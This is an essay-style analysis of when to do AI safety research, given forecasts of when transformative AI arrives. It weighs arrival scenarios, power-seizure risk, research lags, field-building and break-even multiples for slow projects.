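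Mia and Will each estimated the chance of a future close to the best possible one, assuming no takeover. Each multiplied four probabilities: that a tiny group doesn't seize nearly all power, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that they go on to reason and bargain well. If AI arrives in 2035, Mia's figures are 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to 27%, compared with 21% if it arrives in 2027. Will is much more pessimistic, at 6.8% for 2035 and 4.4% for 2027. Both sets of estimates imply that the future is 30 to 50% more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027.

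The 2027 scenario does worse mainly because a sudden jump in AI capabilities would make it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 scenario does worse than 2035 mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. In the note, Mia's figures make the 2035 scenario 93% more valuable than the 2045 one, but the four probabilities listed for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, so the gap should be about 75%. On Will's figures, the gap is 58%. Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first.

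These weights fit into the formula. With w for the weight of each arrival date, d for the number of years by which others would be behind, and G for any benefits that don't depend on finishing, the value of a project is

V = success fraction × benefit × Σ p × w × [F(a − s) − F(a − s − d)] + G,

where Σ means adding up over the arrival dates. If the 2027 scenario has a weight of 1, Mia's figures give about 1.3 for 2035 and 0.75 for 2045, and Will's give about 1.6 and 0.96. Applying the nearest weight to each lump, and the 2045 weight to everything later, changes the 12-point difference on the early forecast to 13 or 14 and the 9-point difference on the broad one to 10 or 11. Compared with the success fraction, this is a minor adjustment.

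Forethought concludes that people who can work on the problem immediately should plan for an earlier arrival of transformative AI than funders should. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do better to target the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk by more than about 1.5 points there. Experienced researchers might manage that, but funders probably couldn't, because new projects need time to hire and train people, and a later arrival might give funders longer to pay for trustworthy AI researchers.

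A person's view of the overall danger also matters. If disaster is unlikely, most of the danger probably comes from transformative AI arriving unusually early, when people are least prepared. If disaster is likely, the scenarios where it can still be prevented may mostly be ones where AI arrives late.

Giving more weight to early scenarios doesn't help a project that can't be ready in them. Research begun in 2027 with lags like those in medicine has less than a 1% chance of being ready by 2030, so the project would gain almost nothing even if each result were worth ten times as much in that scenario. The argument for early scenarios therefore mostly favors faster research, or research that started in the 2010s.

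### Benefits before the research is finished

Even research that never reaches its goal trains people, produces partial results and shows which questions are worth asking.

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) treats these side benefits as the main reason to do research early. At the time, the median expert put an even chance on human-level AI by 2040. Ord argued that people are "nearsighted" about problems so far away. A researcher might spend a decade on the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or on something that better tools would later make easy. Specific research done in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done closer to the arrival of human-level AI. But finding a better direction or bringing in more people could be ten times as valuable early on, and an hour spent building the field might produce a hundred hours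 of work later.

One reply was that research and movement-building are hard to separate. People who only talk about research attract others who like to talk, so attracting researchers takes people doing interesting research. Research also teaches things that planning can't, and a movement that postpones its research may break up before it starts any. Ord had already accepted part of this, writing that the field would need some early research to gain credibility and stay together.

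The research programmes of the 2010s partly support both sides. Some agent foundations work may turn out to concern the wrong kind of system, as Ord's argument would lead us to expect, but learning from human preferences was also specific, early research, and it was quickly used in products. In January 2026, the essay circulated again with a poll on whether the past decade should have seen more community growth and less research. One commenter voted for growth, arguing that the community still lacked the talent needed for its biggest problems.

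Ord may have given too little weight to the fact that some research has to happen in sequence, which is a reason to start early. Each stage depends on the last, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for the missing years. Ord was least certain about this effect because the examples from business covered a couple of years at most. The lag studies suggest that in research the sequence can take decades.

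AI might make it more valuable to train researchers early. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two possibilities. If human and AI research add up, what people do now will be a small part of the total. If human skill multiplies what AI produces, because somebody has to direct and judge the AI's work, a unit of research experience gained today could be worth ten times as much later, to use an illustrative figure. These benefits would be greater if, as Nesov argues, AI could finish incomplete research agendas.

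Even small side benefits can be worth more than the finished result. With medicine's success fraction, the finished result contributes only about 2% of its full benefit on the early forecast, or 0.6% if others would be five years behind. In the second case, trained researchers and partial results would contribute more than the finished result if they were worth 1% of the full benefit. As with the finished result, training counts in a slow programme's favour only to the extent that it is better than what another project would provide. Partial results can also do harm. Ioannidis warns that accepting one false finding makes related false findings look more credible.

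### How much better a slow project has to be

Suppose that a researcher at the start of 2027 has to choose between a slow project and one that will certainly take two years. The fast project will be ready at the start of 2029, which is in time with a probability of 73% on the early forecast and 90% on the broad one. If both projects have the same success fraction, the slow one breaks even when

benefit of slow / benefit of fast = chance for fast / chance for slow.

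With medicine's lags, the slow project has a 13% chance of being ready in time under the early forecast, so its benefit has to be 73 / 12.8 ≈ 5.7 times as large. The next table repeats this calculation for other median lags, keeping the spread at 0.85.

| Median lag of the slow project | In time, early forecast | Benefit needed | In time, broad forecast | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 38% | 1.9 times | 64% | 1.4 times |
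| 17 years | 18% | 4.0 times | 43% | 2.1 times |
| 24 years | 13% | 5.7 times | 35% | 2.6 times |
| 36 years | 8% | 9.4 times | 26% | 3.4 times |

These multiples are lower than "too late to matter" suggests. A method that explained why an AI system's goals would stay the same as it became more capable could easily be worth ten times as much as a better test for one kind of bad behaviour. But the slow project is also more likely to fail. If it has a 5% chance of ever working and the fast one has a 50% chance, every multiple in the table becomes ten times larger. With a 24-year median lag, the slow project would then need 57 times the fast project's benefit on the early forecast and 26 times on the broad one.

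Accounting for neglect raises the multiples further. If a result counts ten times as much when transformative AI arrives before 2035, as in Cotton-Barratt's median estimate of resources, the multiples for a 24-year lag rise from 5.7 and 2.6 to about 18 and 8, again assuming equal success fractions. A twofold weight, which is closer to what Ord's point about uncertain growth supports, gives about 8 and 3.5.

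If AI makes both projects four times as fast from 2027, the slow project's chances of being ready in time rise to 42% and 68%. The fast project would be ready by the middle of 2027, with chances of 90% and nearly 100%. The slow project would then need only 2.1 and 1.5 times the fast one's benefit to be equally worth doing.

If a line of research from 2016 is still unused but will eventually be used, it has a better chance of being in time than a new one. Its chances are 22% and 44%, so continuing it breaks even with the two-year project if its benefit is about 3.3 and 2 times as large, respectively. This assumes that both projects are equally likely to succeed, but a theory that has gone a decade without an application is probably less likely to.

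Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival, because the best option is often several times better than the next. This is a judgement, but it fits Ord's own forecast. On that forecast, a 5-year project keeps 80% of its value and a 10-year project keeps somewhat less than 60%, so either could still beat an alternative half as good that paid off immediately. The guess doesn't extend to research that takes as long to pay off as medical research does. A new project with those lags keeps only 35% of its value on the same forecast, so it would have to start out nearly three times as good as the immediate alternative, even before allowing for the chance that it fails.
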